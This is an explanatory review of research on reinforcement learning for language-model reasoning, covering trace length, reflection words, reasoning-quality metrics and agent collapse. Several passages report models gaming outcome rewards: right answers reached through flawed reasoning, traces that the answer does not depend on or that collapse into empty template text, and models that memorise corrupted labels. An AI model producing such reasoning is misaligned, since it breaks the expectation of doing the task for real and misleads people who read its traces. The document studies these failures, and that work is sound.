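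Liu and colleagues tested this by removing the division by length, along with GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. They called the result Dr. GRPO and compared it with GRPO on a Qwen base model with 1.5 billion parameters. Traces grew under both methods while the reward was rising. Under GRPO they kept growing after the improvement slowed, but Dr. GRPO prevented this. It also made wrong answers on test problems much shorter, with no loss of reasoning performance.

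Liu and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Still, the standard deviation is the same for every answer to a question, so dividing by it can't directly favour long wrong answers over short ones. It is less certain how much of this applies to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because the formula in the *Nature* paper doesn't divide by length and DeepSeek did not release its training code.

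PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO modifies, has no such division in its formula, but Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they checked. Researchers who used those implementations and saw traces grow may have been seeing an effect of the same bias.

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) measured the lengths of right and wrong answers separately in *RL in Name Only?*, using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. As they trained a small Qwen model with GRPO, its wrong answers first got shorter and then much longer, while its right answers grew only slightly. When they trained the model on its right answers alone, lengths stayed roughly level.

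The length bias would produce this pattern, and Samineni and colleagues call the bias the primary cause of longer answers. But training on right answers alone also reached only 54% accuracy, compared with 71% under GRPO. Leaving out the wrong answers removed something useful as well as the extra text, so the growth in length may not have been entirely an artefact.

Dividing by length can even make traces shorter. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with a variant, GSPO, under otherwise identical settings, and found that traces grew under GRPO but shrank under GSPO. Both algorithms exclude from the update any text whose probability has already changed too much, but GSPO excludes far more of it, and more from wrong answers than from right ones. Right answers then dominate the update, and among these, dividing by length favours the shorter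 ones. Cancelling the division in GSPO made traces grow faster and improved accuracy.

The comparison with Dr. GRPO suggests that the bias matters in GRPO. Liu, Yin and colleagues think it matters little there because right and wrong answers roughly balance, but the comparison seems to be better evidence because it tested a direct change to GRPO.

Trace length also depends on the training questions. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a model with GSPO on a mix of science and chart questions, its traces shrank, but they grew after the researchers added harder mathematics problems. In *SRPO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training on mathematics made traces longer, while training on programming improved programming scores with little growth in length. They gave every token equal weight regardless of the length of its answer, so unequal weighting does not explain the growth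 during mathematics training. The most natural explanation is that longer reasoning helped on those problems.

Longer traces are not always better. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that a method that discourages unnecessary length often produced both shorter traces and higher scores than GRPO. A developer who tracks only trace length could mistake that improvement for a failure.

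### Gradual change in other training runs

Xie and colleagues looked for a sudden "aha moment" in their own run. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The model must work out from the islanders' statements which of them are knights. A program can generate these puzzles at any chosen difficulty, and each has a single answer that is easy to check.

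In Xie and colleagues' experiment, the average response grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 over the first 1,000 steps. Words such as "check" and "verify" became steadily more frequent over 1,800 steps, with no sudden jump, and the model was already checking and exploring alternatives by step 10. Accuracy on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89%, and scores on AIME problems more than doubled, which shows that a model can improve greatly without an abrupt change. DeepSeek-R1-Zero may still have had one, since Xie and colleagues used a much smaller model, a different algorithm and a starting model already trained to follow instructions.

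Xie and colleagues also compared the rewards of responses with and without particular words. Responses containing "verify" or "re-evaluate" earned higher rewards than those without, while responses containing "recheck" earned lower ones. They suggest that the model wrote "recheck" when it was unsure of its answer. The unhyphenated "reevaluate" also went with lower rewards, but it almost never appeared, so its score rests on very few responses. The difference between the two spellings illustrates how little a correlation between one word and the reward can show about reasoning.

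In two further runs from the same base model, one model became more accurate while its responses got slightly shorter, and the other's responses kept getting longer without any gain in accuracy. The runs differed in both their settings and the difficulty of their puzzles, so they don't show what caused the difference, but they do show that length alone can't distinguish a successful run from a failed one.

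Zhang and colleagues also reported a rise in reflection, measured as the number of responses that contained phrases such as "recheck", "wait" or "another approach". This number tends to rise as responses get longer, even if the model uses the phrases at the same rate per token. If a word appeared at random once per 1,000 tokens on average, about 39% of 500-token responses would contain it, compared with about 86% of 2,000-token responses.

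### Useful habits and silent checks

Reading for behaviours instead of single words gives a more informative record. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, had GPT-4o-mini look for four of them:

- **Verification:** checking an intermediate result.
- **Backtracking:** dropping an approach after finding that it fails.
- **Subgoal setting:** breaking the problem into smaller steps.
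- **Backward chaining:** working back from the desired result.

Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have about 3 billion parameters each, both started with low scores when trained on Countdown. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate. It finished at about 60% accuracy, while Llama reached only about 30%. Qwen showed more of all four behaviours than Llama before training. Its improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, which remained rare in Llama.

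To find out whether the behaviours caused the improvement, the researchers first trained Llama on a small set of example traces that displayed them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with the right behaviours but wrong final answers worked just as well. When the traces were the same length but filled with placeholder tokens, Llama stayed at about 30–35%. The useful examples gave Llama a way of searching for the answer that training could then reinforce.

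Llama could also learn the four behaviours from material other than Countdown. The researchers gave it extra training on mathematical web pages selected for these behaviours and rewritten as worked answers. It then improved about as much as Qwen, while a version trained on pages with few such behaviours improved little.

Judging by these experiments, the behaviours are a useful guide before training starts, at least for a game that depends on trying many combinations. They are less useful for tracking progress during training. When the examples had taught Llama all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. A fall in the total could therefore mean that the model was dropping behaviours that didn't help. The counts also depend on GPT-4o-mini's labels, and Kou and colleagues warn that automated judges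 can reverse the trends human readers find.

Later in training, Qwen stopped writing out many of its checks, such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". It wrote one combination after another until it reached the target, without noting why it rejected the earlier ones. A count of written verifications would fall at this point, although the model still stopped at the right combination. The network can compare a result with the target without writing anything, because the comparison is a short calculation.

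Reflection can also disappear because models learn to stop using a checker that does more harm than good. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) describes small models that could choose whether to check each step, with a checker whose error rate the researchers controlled. GRPO raised the share of steps with a check to 59.8% when the checker wrongly rejected 10% of correct steps, but reduced it to zero when the checker wrongly rejected 40%.

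So a count can rise without any learning, and it can fall because a skill has become silent or because the model has given up a bad habit. To find out what the words signal at a given checkpoint, Kou and colleagues give the model the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted. They then record whether the model writes "wait" or a similar word within the next two sentences. From the results they calculate

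d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model reacts to an error, and the false-alarm rate is how often it reacts when there is none. The function z converts each rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that reacts to 60% of errors and 20% of correct beginnings has a d′ of about 1.1. If further training raised those rates to 90% and 60%, the model would write far more reflection words but would be no better at telling errors from correct steps, because its d′ would be about 1.0.

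During OLMo-3's reinforcement learning, reflection words became a better indicator of whether a step was wrong. The model also became more likely to write them in general, so the increase in their count overstated how much its error detection had improved.

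## Training records: whether the reasoning improves along with the answers

A rising score doesn't show that a model reasons better, because wrong reasoning can lead to a right answer. On a 2024 AIME problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola, the base model Qwen2.5-32B assumed without justification that the rhombus was a square. It then placed the crossing point of the diagonals on the hyperbola, although the problem puts it at the origin. Its answer, 480, was correct, so an automatic check would have given it full reward.

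### Scoring the trace as well as the answer

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, report this case and propose a measure that excludes such successes. It builds on Pass@K, the probability that at least one of K samples has the right answer. CoT-Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K samples has both the right answer and right reasoning. Suppose a model writes G samples, of which C have the right answer and D have right reasoning as well. Then

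Pass@K = 1 − (G−C choose K) / (G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G−D choose K) / (G choose K)

In each formula, the fraction is the chance that K samples drawn from the G samples include no success. If 4 of 10 samples have the correct answer but only one of those also has correct reasoning, Pass@1 is 40% and CoT-Pass@1 is 10%. With five samples, Pass@5 is 98% and CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

The measure was a response to a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that trained models beat their base models at Pass@1 but that the base models overtook them as K grew. They concluded that training only sharpens a model, making it more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and that it loses some other solutions.

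The curves can cross if, for example, a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 60% on one but lowers it to zero on the other. Average Pass@1 then rises from 2% to 30%, but average Pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%.

Wen and colleagues object that many of the base model's late successes are guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

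### How the reasoning changed over training

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it that other researchers had trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. A smaller reasoning model judged each trace three times. Wen's team calculated results for traces that passed at least one, at least two, or all three judgments, and checked some cases by hand.

On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the base model caught up with the trained model on Pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to K = 1,024. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which came out after the base model's training data ended. On two easier sets, the base model could also reason correctly given enough attempts, and on a set with many physics questions, training did not improve performance.

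The researchers then repeated the training and judged traces as it progressed. Correct reasoning became more common within the first 20 steps, on both training questions and new ones. By step 400, the model gave the correct answer nearly every time on most of the training questions they examined. But for the median question, the judge accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of the correct answers.

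A theorem in the paper helps explain both the improvement and why it stopped short. Let p be the share of samples with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that incorrect reasoning does. In a large group, the average GRPO scores are

correct reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

incorrect reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, correct reasoning scores about +1.0 on average and incorrect reasoning about −0.4. Training therefore favours correct reasoning as long as it leads to the right answer more often. But a lucky answer still earns the same score as a sound one, and once every answer in the group is right, GRPO no longer penalizes any flawed reasoning that remains.

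Wen and colleagues also ran a test that didn't rely on the judge, in which they trained fresh copies of the base model on traces from different stages of the run. Copies trained on later traces improved more, and a copy trained on the finished model's traces came close to that model's Pass@1. Even late traces with identifiable errors led to more improvement than early ones. This shows that the traces became more useful for training, but not necessarily more correct, since Gandhi and colleagues had found that models could learn good habits just as well from examples with wrong answers.

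### Does training only sharpen the base model?

For this base model on hard mathematics, the results count against the strongest version of the sharpening claim. Training made sound derivations common on problems where 1,024 samples from the base model contained few or none. That doesn't prove the base model could never produce them, and the result depends on the judge.

It also may not hold for newer models. Wen and colleagues found no clear gap at large K in mathematics when training started from a model that had already learned from another model's traces. In programming, however, training the same starting model raised Pass@K even at K = 1,024, which is fairly good evidence of new ability because it is hard to guess a program that passes its tests.

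*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) audited the measure with its original judging instructions. CoT-Pass@K differed from Pass@K on the Qwen2.5 base model but added almost nothing on current models. Allowing longer answers raised Pass@64 by more than 50 percentage points, while the difference between the two measures stayed at zero. Current models may rarely reach right answers through wrong reasoning, or the judge may miss their mistakes.

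Length limits can also distort the comparison between a base model and its trained version. Base models tend to write longer, less focused traces, so a tight limit cuts off more of their answers. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) warns that this can make the two models' pass@k curves cross falsely or hide a real crossing.

Even a fair comparison at large K counts a problem as solved if one attempt in hundreds succeeds. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, which counts only problems that the model solves at a success rate of at least τ, a chosen threshold, and finds that this metric ranks training methods differently from pass@k. By that standard, raising a success rate from 1% to 80% extends what the model can do, even if some would call it sharpening.

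### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A trace can contain correct mathematics that the model didn't need. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, therefore measured two other properties:

- **Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR):** The researchers cut the trace off after each token, make the model answer at once, and compare the probability of its original answer with the probability after the full trace. They average the difference over all the cuts, using a statistical distance called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A CIR of zero means that cutting the trace never changed the probability.
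- **Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR):** The researchers remove the answer from the trace and ask a second model to work it out, once with the question and once without. The trace scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise.

They trained three Qwen2.5 models and one Llama model, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 40 tasks from a puzzle collection called ReasoningGym. Each task had its own training run. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

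Some traces became almost empty. On futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs, the Llama model ended up writing "reasoning process here", a phrase copied from its instructions.

A low CIR can have other causes. If a model finds the answer early and spends the rest of the trace checking it, most of the cuts make no difference. The score is also low when the model remains unsure of its answer throughout. But Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer without reasoning, as a control. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason finished about 5 points less accurate than the one trained to answer directly, while on the other tasks it finished 18 points more accurate. So the trace does seem to have been unnecessary on the low-scoring tasks.

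Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was to train the model on a few worked traces from a stronger model, o3-mini, before reinforcement learning. They tried this on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero:

| Worked traces | Final CIR | Final SR | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | about 0.05 | under 0.1 | about 30% |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 | roughly 50–63% |
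| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 | roughly 50–63% |

The second remedy added CIR or SR to the reward. Rewarding either one generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. However, the resulting traces weren't always sensible, even when the answer depended heavily on them. When asked how many swaps would make a binary string alternate, a model rewarded for CIR wrote two lists of apparently arbitrary numbers and concluded that the answer was 557.

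### Do the two studies conflict?

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Wen and colleagues examined whether the written reasoning was correct, mostly in competition mathematics, while Yu and colleagues examined whether the answer depended on it, mostly in puzzles. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

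Wen and colleagues' theorem suggests why the tasks differ. If the network can find the answer without the trace, correct and incorrect reasoning lead to that answer about equally often. Then α − β is close to zero, and training does little to improve the reasoning in the trace.

Whether the reasoning improves also depends on the model's size. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) used a language model to judge 80 responses to complex questions before and after training. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of responses with step-by-step reasoning rose from 40% to 97.5%, and the share with errors in the derivation fell from 85% to 47.5%. In a 3-billion-parameter model, explicit reasoning became less common, and 96% of responses had none after training.

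The measures can also give conflicting results for a single trace. Yu and colleagues illustrate the improvement on MATH with a problem about the area between two V-shaped lines. The trained model's longer trace reaches the right answer, 4.5, by calculating the area of a triangle that isn't the region in question. A strict judge would reject this trace under CoT-Pass@K, though the answer may well have depended on it.

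### Early saturation

The reward curve itself gives some warning of poor learning. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen and Llama models with very few examples, wrong answer labels, or rewards based on the model's own outputs. They defined saturation as the first step at which the average training reward reached 99% of its highest value in the run. These are their results from training on just eight mathematics problems:

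| Model | Saturation step | Gain by then on 500 MATH problems | Best further gain | Gain by then on hard science questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 points | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 points | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 points | −1.9 | 3.9 |

The models that generalized had a long phase in which reward and test scores rose together. Llama reached a near-perfect reward sooner but generalized less to new problems. When the researchers corrupted the answer labels, Llama's reward curve stayed almost the same, which suggests that it was memorizing whatever answers it was given.

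The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Qwen models were base models while this Llama model had already learned to follow instructions. Some of Qwen's gain may have come from learning the answer format. The first two rows also show that a longer rise doesn't always mean a larger gain.

Rahman and colleagues then used a language model to judge whether each trace logically supported its answer. They call this faithfulness, though it doesn't measure whether the trace reflects the network's computation. In mathematics, far fewer of Llama's correct answers than Qwen's had a trace that supported them. Llama's responses were also more varied, so a lack of exploration doesn't explain the early saturation.

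In science and on graph puzzles, the share of supported answers did not separate the models well. Variety among supported traces separated them better, and it was highest for the models that generalized best in all three subjects. The traces therefore help explain why a reward rises quickly, but a single score for their logic isn't enough to predict success.

The researchers tested the explanation by giving Llama extra training before reinforcement learning. When that training used worked reasoning traces, Llama's reward later rose for longer, it produced more supported answers and its test scores improved. Training on final solutions to the same problems mostly failed to produce these gains. Training first on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text made the worked traces more effective but could not replace them. The result fits the idea that sound reasoning prevents early saturation, although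 worked traces also teach a model many other things.

### When agents' reasoning becomes repetitive

An agent acts over several turns and sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. Its reward often arrives only at the end, so it gives little information about which thoughts helped. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen models on four tasks, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Frozen Lake, in which the agent walks across slippery ice. Several runs improved at first and then collapsed.

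In the simplest task, the model chose between two options with symbolic names, such as Dragon and Phoenix. One always gave a reward of 0.15, and the other gave a reward of 1 a quarter of the time. Before training, the model's reasoning included guesses about what the names might imply. By step 150, it wrote near-copies of "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon." The researchers call this pattern the Echo Trap. In their illustration of the task, Dragon is the better option, so the repetitive text names the right choice but no longer gives a reason for it.

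Traces also shrank, from 66 tokens to 18 in this task and from 307 to 90 in Sokoban over 200 steps. Some incoherent or invented reasoning still earned high rewards. In the two-option task, models trained to reason did better with unfamiliar names than models trained without reasoning (100% against 81%). In Sokoban, both kinds of model were about equally successful, so traces may have shrunk there because reasoning brought no advantage.

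Numerical signals often changed before performance fell. The most useful was the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task:

| Task, trained with PPO | Spread of rewards | Average reward | Gradient spikes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen Lake | falls sharply at step 40 | collapses at step 90 | step 90 |
| Two options | lowest around step 70 | peaks at step 120 | step 170 |
| Sokoban | falls near step 10 | falls near step 10 | step 110 |

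Training was unlikely to recover after a gradient spike, which is a sudden jump in the size of the change that training calls for. Entropy fell smoothly in healthy runs, while sudden rises or erratic changes often accompanied collapse. In Sokoban, the spread of rewards gave no advance warning. A narrow spread can also mean that the model has mastered the task, so the spread needs checking against the average reward.

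Discarding tasks with a narrow spread helped. In Frozen Lake, training on the half with the widest spread prevented the collapse altogether.

### Reasoning that ignores the task

Entropy can look healthy while the reasoning becomes useless. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, describe template collapse, in which a model varies its wording but writes much the same thing whatever the task. They separate two kinds of variety, with X for the input and Z for the reasoning:

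H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

The middle term, mutual information, is how much a trace reveals about its input. The last term is the variety among traces for the same input, which ordinary entropy measures track. Mutual information can fall to zero while this variety stays high.

To estimate how much the traces depend on their prompts, the researchers calculate the probability the model assigns to each trace after every prompt in a batch, then check whether the trace's own prompt gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, a trace unrelated to its prompt would be matched correctly only 1.6% of the time.

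In their runs, this matching score fell before task success did. Across runs with different settings, the best version of the measure had a correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy, so it is a better warning sign than entropy but still a modest one. In one Sokoban comparison, however, discarding middling attempts raised success from 12.9% to 16.8% while the mutual information measure fell from 0.83 to 0.20. A model could also get a high matching score by copying task details into its trace without using them.

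The proposed cause is again a narrow spread of rewards. The reward then has little influence on the update, while the training terms that keep the model close to its starting point or keep its text varied stay equally strong for every task. Training only on the tasks with the widest spread of rewards raised Sokoban success from 12.9% to 28.9% in the main PPO comparison, but it made little difference in some other settings and slightly worsened results in a few.

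### What reading traces adds to the other signals

Accuracy on new problems is still the best measure of whether a model is improving. Reward on the training questions can rise through memorization, and entropy can stay high even when the reasoning has stopped responding to the task. Traces are more useful for explaining why accuracy is rising or has stalled.

An occasional right answer to a hard problem might be a first sign of learning or just a lucky guess. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) examined problems on which models failed to improve with training. A language-model judge rated the reasoning as poor even when the answer was correct, and the reasoning didn't improve over training. Training still rewarded these answers, but the poor reasoning behind them was a reason to doubt that more of the same training would help.

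*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) points out that checking a whole trace is usually harder than checking its answer, so a model that struggles to check answers is unlikely to judge the reasoning reliably. Trace scores are therefore least trustworthy on the hardest problems, where lucky guesses are also most likely to mislead.

A developer also can't tell from reading the trace whether the model needed it to reach the answer. They can test that directly by training a second copy to answer without reasoning, as Yu and colleagues did. If both copies do equally well on new problems, the accuracy gain is real, but the trace is a poor guide to how the model achieved it.

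## Annotated traces: how often models correct themselves and whether it helps

When a model changes course partway through a trace, it may be correcting a mistake. To find out, researchers label the change and ask whether it improved the answer. Improvement is hard to judge because a trace doesn't record what the model would have written without the change.

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro examined more than a million traces and concluded that models rarely change their approach and that doing so seldom helps. Studies that track the answer within each trace find a small net benefit. Some models correct far more errors when prompted to look again, but they also change some right answers to wrong ones.

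### Counting changes of approach

The researchers trained Qwen and Llama models with GRPO on mathematics, cryptic crossword clues, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to let one out. For the main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, they saved 20 checkpoints, one every 50 training steps. Each checkpoint answered every test problem eight times at each of four temperatures. They also trained two larger models on mathematics only, and the three models together produced 1,043,200 traces.

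To find reasoning shifts, a program searched each trace for phrases such as "wait", "scratch that" and "doesn't fit". If it found one, GPT-4o judged whether the model had really revised its plan. Doubtful cases counted as no shift. By this method, 6.31% of all traces contained a shift.

The researchers checked the judge against people using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

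κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o matched the majority vote of human volunteers on 18 of 20 traces. Chance agreement was about 51%, which gives a fairly high kappa of 0.79, but 20 traces is a small sample for validating labels on a million. The volunteers agreed with one another only 70% of the time, for a kappa of 0.42, so people don't find it easy to say what counts as a shift either.

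The volunteers had instructions to ignore small arithmetic fixes, so they would not count changing 78 to 68 in the 17 × 24 trace as a shift, even though it could make the final answer correct. The 6.31% figure is an estimate of how often models visibly change their approach, and they may make smaller corrections much more often.

### Why shifted traces were less accurate

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time and traces without one 16.44% of the time. Most of that gap comes from mixing the three tasks together:

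| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.22% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.65% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.32% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.50% | 28.2% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.04% | 28.2% | 45.7% |

The small model almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle, whether or not it changed approach. These puzzles supplied about 83% of its shifted traces, which lowers the average accuracy for shifts. Without Rush Hour, accuracy calculated from the published figures is about 15% with a shift and 28% without one.

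Difficulty can distort the comparison within a task too, since a model probably changes approach more often on problems it can't solve. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the same problem. In mathematics, this reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to about 8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 38 to about 8 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 18 to about 5 for Llama. When they analysed each of the small model's lower temperatures separately, the estimated effect in mathematics was about one point or less.

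Even this comparison doesn't show that shifts do harm. Suppose a model attempts one problem 100 times, and its first approach works in 80 of them. In the other 20 it runs into a contradiction, changes approach, and gets the right answer 6 times. Traces with a shift are then right 30% of the time and the rest 100% of the time, even though the shifts gained six correct answers and lost none. A fairer test would stop the model at the shift and compare continuations that change approach with continuations that don't, much as Du and colleagues resampled traces from each step.

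The results support the claim that an answer is less likely to be right when its trace contains a shift, at least in mathematics. They don't support the stronger claim, which the paper makes in places, that shifts generally harm accuracy.

### The search for "aha" moments

DeepSeek's researchers had presented one striking interruption as an "aha moment". D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro turned the idea into something they could count. In their definition, a model has an "aha" moment on a problem at a given checkpoint if three conditions hold:

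1. **Earlier failure:** at every earlier checkpoint, its chance of solving the problem was below a threshold δ₁.
2. **Earlier stability:** at every earlier checkpoint, the share of its traces containing a shift was below a threshold δ₂.
3. **Gain:** at this checkpoint, traces with a shift are right more often than all traces taken together, by more than δ₃.

All three thresholds defaulted to 0.125, or one in eight. With eight samples per checkpoint, the first two conditions therefore require that the model had never solved the problem before and had never changed approach on it.

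Such moments were very rare. In a search over thresholds for the small model, even the most favourable ones flagged well under 1% of the pairs of maths problem and checkpoint. Traces with a shift had no reliable advantage in those pairs either.

Some of the qualifying cases are hard to call insight. In each of the paper's five mathematics examples, only one of the eight samples contained a shift, and it was also the only one marked correct. Accuracy "given a shift" is therefore 100% for each example, 87.5 points above the average of 12.5%. In one example, the task was to find an angle in a hexagon. The model calculated −40°, wrote that an angle should be positive, and answered 40, which the automatic check accepted.

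At least some of the shifts in the crossword traces were copied from the prompt. The model's instructions included a worked solution to the clue "Shoe liner at home on fish", with a false start, a remark that "we must rethink", and the answer INSOLE. The same clue appears among the test clues, and the paper's example of an "aha" moment on it repeats the worked solution almost word for word. Copying could help explain why shifts went with higher accuracy on crosswords at low temperatures, where copying is most likely. But the paper gives conflicting figures for that advantage. One analysis of the 83,200 crossword traces puts shifted traces 10.5 points ahead, and another puts them 6.2 points behind.

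Shifts also didn't become more useful as training went on. But the models didn't improve much during training, so a change would have been hard to see. The small model's score rose from 31% to 35% in mathematics and from 7.7% to 10% on crosswords. Even Llama, which gained the most of these models, improved by about 8 points in mathematics, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero gained more than 60 points on the AIME.

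### How far the result extends

The study limited mathematics answers to 750 tokens. A model that uses 400 tokens on a failed approach has little room left for another, so the limit could make shifted traces less accurate. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's correct answers to MATH problems averaged more than 750 tokens.

The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o to see whether the pattern held for stronger models, but the results are hard to interpret. The main text gives DeepSeek-R1's shift rate in mathematics as 0.00–0.25%, while a table in the appendix gives 4.70–5.17%. DeepSeek-R1 was also right only 53–56% of the time when it didn't change approach. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models exceed 95% on the same 500 problems. The set-up, perhaps the length limit in the prompt, seems to have kept DeepSeek-R1 from working normally.

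The detector results conflict in a similar way. As a check, the researchers counted every trace that contained a phrase from their list, without asking GPT-4o whether the plan had changed. At temperature 0.7, this looser method found shifts in 0.6% of Rush Hour traces, while the main analysis found them in 11.4%. The looser method should find more shifts, so the two figures can't both come from the same traces labelled as the paper describes.

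A detector that starts from a list of phrases will also miss changes of approach that the model doesn't announce. Qwen stopped writing out its checks when Gandhi and colleagues trained it on Countdown, so such a detector would have found nothing there. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) avoids this problem by inserting an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a trace and scoring the reasoning and the final answer separately. If the written reasoning is wrong but the answer is right, the model has recovered without writing out the correction.

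Reflective phrases were no better a guide in models that answer questions about images. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) compared the base model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two versions that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning. The paper sampled 16 responses to each of a set of visual mathematics problems and searched them for words such as "re-evaluate" and "re-check".

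| Model | Frequency of reflective phrases | Accuracy where they appear | Score on the whole problem set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.07 | 20.17 | 24.87 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 6.59 | 18.98 | 26.61 |
| MM-Eureka | 11.98 | 18.68 | 28.36 |

Training made the models better overall and made the phrases more common, but responses with the phrases became slightly less accurate. The paper suggests the phrases may be "a mirage". Question difficulty could again explain the pattern. If a model stopped hesitating over easy questions, it would write these phrases mainly on hard ones, and the responses containing them would become less accurate even if each check helped.

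### Following the answer through one trace

Kang and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by comparing answers within each trace. They had a language model mark every line that contained a candidate answer, then checked whether each candidate was right. If the first candidate is wrong and the last one is right, the model has corrected itself, however hard the problem was. Human reviewers accepted 94% of the 426 marked candidates they checked.

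They applied this to eight reasoning models, from 7 to 685 billion parameters, and collected 3,427 traces from each. More than 90% of the passages between one candidate answer and the next ended by confirming the earlier answer, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate took up 17% to 48% of all tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

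The 2% figure understates how useful correction was, because most first answers were already right. Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer lowered its average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. About 19% of its answers were wrong at that point, and letting it continue would have corrected a net fifth of them. On the 2025 AIME, stopping early reduced accuracy from 70.8% to 65.0%.

The method also ignores everything before the first candidate. In the 17 × 24 trace, the only candidate is 408, and the correction of 78 comes earlier, so Kang and colleagues would count it as ordinary forward reasoning. Their result concerns checking a finished answer, so it doesn't measure how often models catch slips along the way.

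The models checked their answers more on easy problems than on hard ones. This suggests that much of the checking is habit, since models that checked when they had reason to doubt an answer would be expected to check more on hard problems.

To see what reflective traces teach a model, Kang and colleagues then cut correct traces at the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained two models on the resulting texts, with the same number of tokens in each training set. Models trained on the longest versions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain, and later corrections for only 0.3. The models didn't write more before their first answer, so they hadn't just moved the checking earlier. The researchers suggest that the extra reflection showed the models more ways to solve each problem.

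Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. In the two models with copies available from before and after it, first answers improved by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of later reflection grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points. This fits the finding that shifts didn't become more helpful during training, and here the gains were larger and the comparison was better.

### Errors that models correct only in other people's text

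A model that leaves an error standing may not know better, or it may know better and fail to use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains it. In the other, it sits at the start of the model's own response, and the model continues from there. The blind spot is

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

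For example, if a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the error and 20% of the time when the error is in its own text, its blind spot is 75%.

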